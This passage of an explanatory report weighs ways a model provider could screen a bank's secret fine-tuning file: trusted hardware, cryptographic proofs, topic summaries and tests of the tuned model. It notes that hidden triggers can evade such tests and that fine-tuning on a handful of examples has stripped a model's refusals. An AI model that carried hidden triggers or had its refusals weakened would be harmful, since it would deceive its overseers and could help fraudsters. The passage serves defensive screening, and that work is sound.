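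Proofs are also hard to use with hosted models, because whoever runs the training needs both the data and the weights in readable form, while the bank wants to keep its data secret and the provider its weights. Proofs alone therefore suit a bank that tunes an open-weight model on its own computers and then wants a host to accept it. Training a secret model would still require a TEE or very slow encrypted computation.

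In *ZKPROV* (2025), a designated authority approves the dataset, and the model's owner then proves that the model is tied to that dataset without revealing its contents. The authority presumably has to see the data, but the provider doesn't. The authority could be an auditor that the bank already trusts with customers' records.

### Testing only the tuned model

The provider can also test only the finished model, without reading the file. The bank then only has to trust the provider not to try to extract the calls from the model. However, these tests can miss behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

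Liang and colleagues extend testing to cases where the tester can't see the weights either. The tester chooses what to measure, then the model's owner commits to the weights. The tester reveals the test texts only after that, so the owner can't adjust the model to suit them. The owner runs the test and proves that the committed model got the reported score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate 131 seconds of proving time for the main operations, and checking the proof takes under half a second.

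A host could use this to check a model the bank had tuned elsewhere. But the timings come from separate benchmarks of individual operations on artificial inputs, not from a complete test of a real tuned model. One of the proposed safety scores measures the probability the model assigns to a given refusal, not whether it would refuse in a conversation. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broad guarantee of safety.

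### What would the provider learn about the bank's file?

The table shows plausible results for the bank's 5,000 examples.

| Method | What the provider might receive | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scan that keeps a verdict | "Failed: fraud" | Whether the fraud is in the calls or in the answers the model learns |
| Screening in a TEE | The same verdict, with evidence that the agreed screen produced it | The same |
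| Summary by topic | "Callers pose as bank staff to steal savings" | Whether the model learns to spot the callers or imitate them |
| Noisy counts from a TEE | About 4,800 answers that name a fraud and 200 that continue one | Whether any single example is dangerous |
| Cryptographic proof | No proof of a pass, because the file fails the screen | Why it fails |
| Test of the tuned model | How often it writes a scam when asked | What in the file caused this, and whether a trigger exists |

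Most of these results would mislead the provider because they describe the file's subject rather than what it teaches the model. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the customer's answers, not the text in the prompts. The 4,800 examples whose answer is a label such as "impersonation" therefore mainly teach the model to recognise fraud, while the 200 whose answer is the caller's next line teach it to commit fraud.

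A screen could therefore check the answers separately and use the prompts only for context. It would clear most of the file without anyone reading more of it. This would also help customers like Ayala, whose classifier data failed Microsoft's scan because some examples were violent. The provider should still test the tuned model for weakened refusals.

The bank has a good reason for the 200 rehearsal examples, but a model tuned on them could help a real fraudster, so flagging them isn't an ordinary false alarm. Whether to allow tuning on them depends on who will use the model, which the provider can't learn from the training file. The bank could put these examples in a separate job, limit the resulting model to its training department and keep them out of the fraud detector's training data.

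If the provider and the bank still disagree, an outside auditor could decide, as with a disputed misuse alert. The auditor would read the flagged examples at the bank and check that the file matches the fingerprint from the TEE.

The auditor could read all 200 rehearsal examples in a day or two, but would probably only sample the other 4,800. If 300 chosen at random were all harmless, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 4,800 were harmful. But 1% would be 48 examples, and Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on just ten. The auditor can settle disputes about flagged examples, but software still has to check every line.
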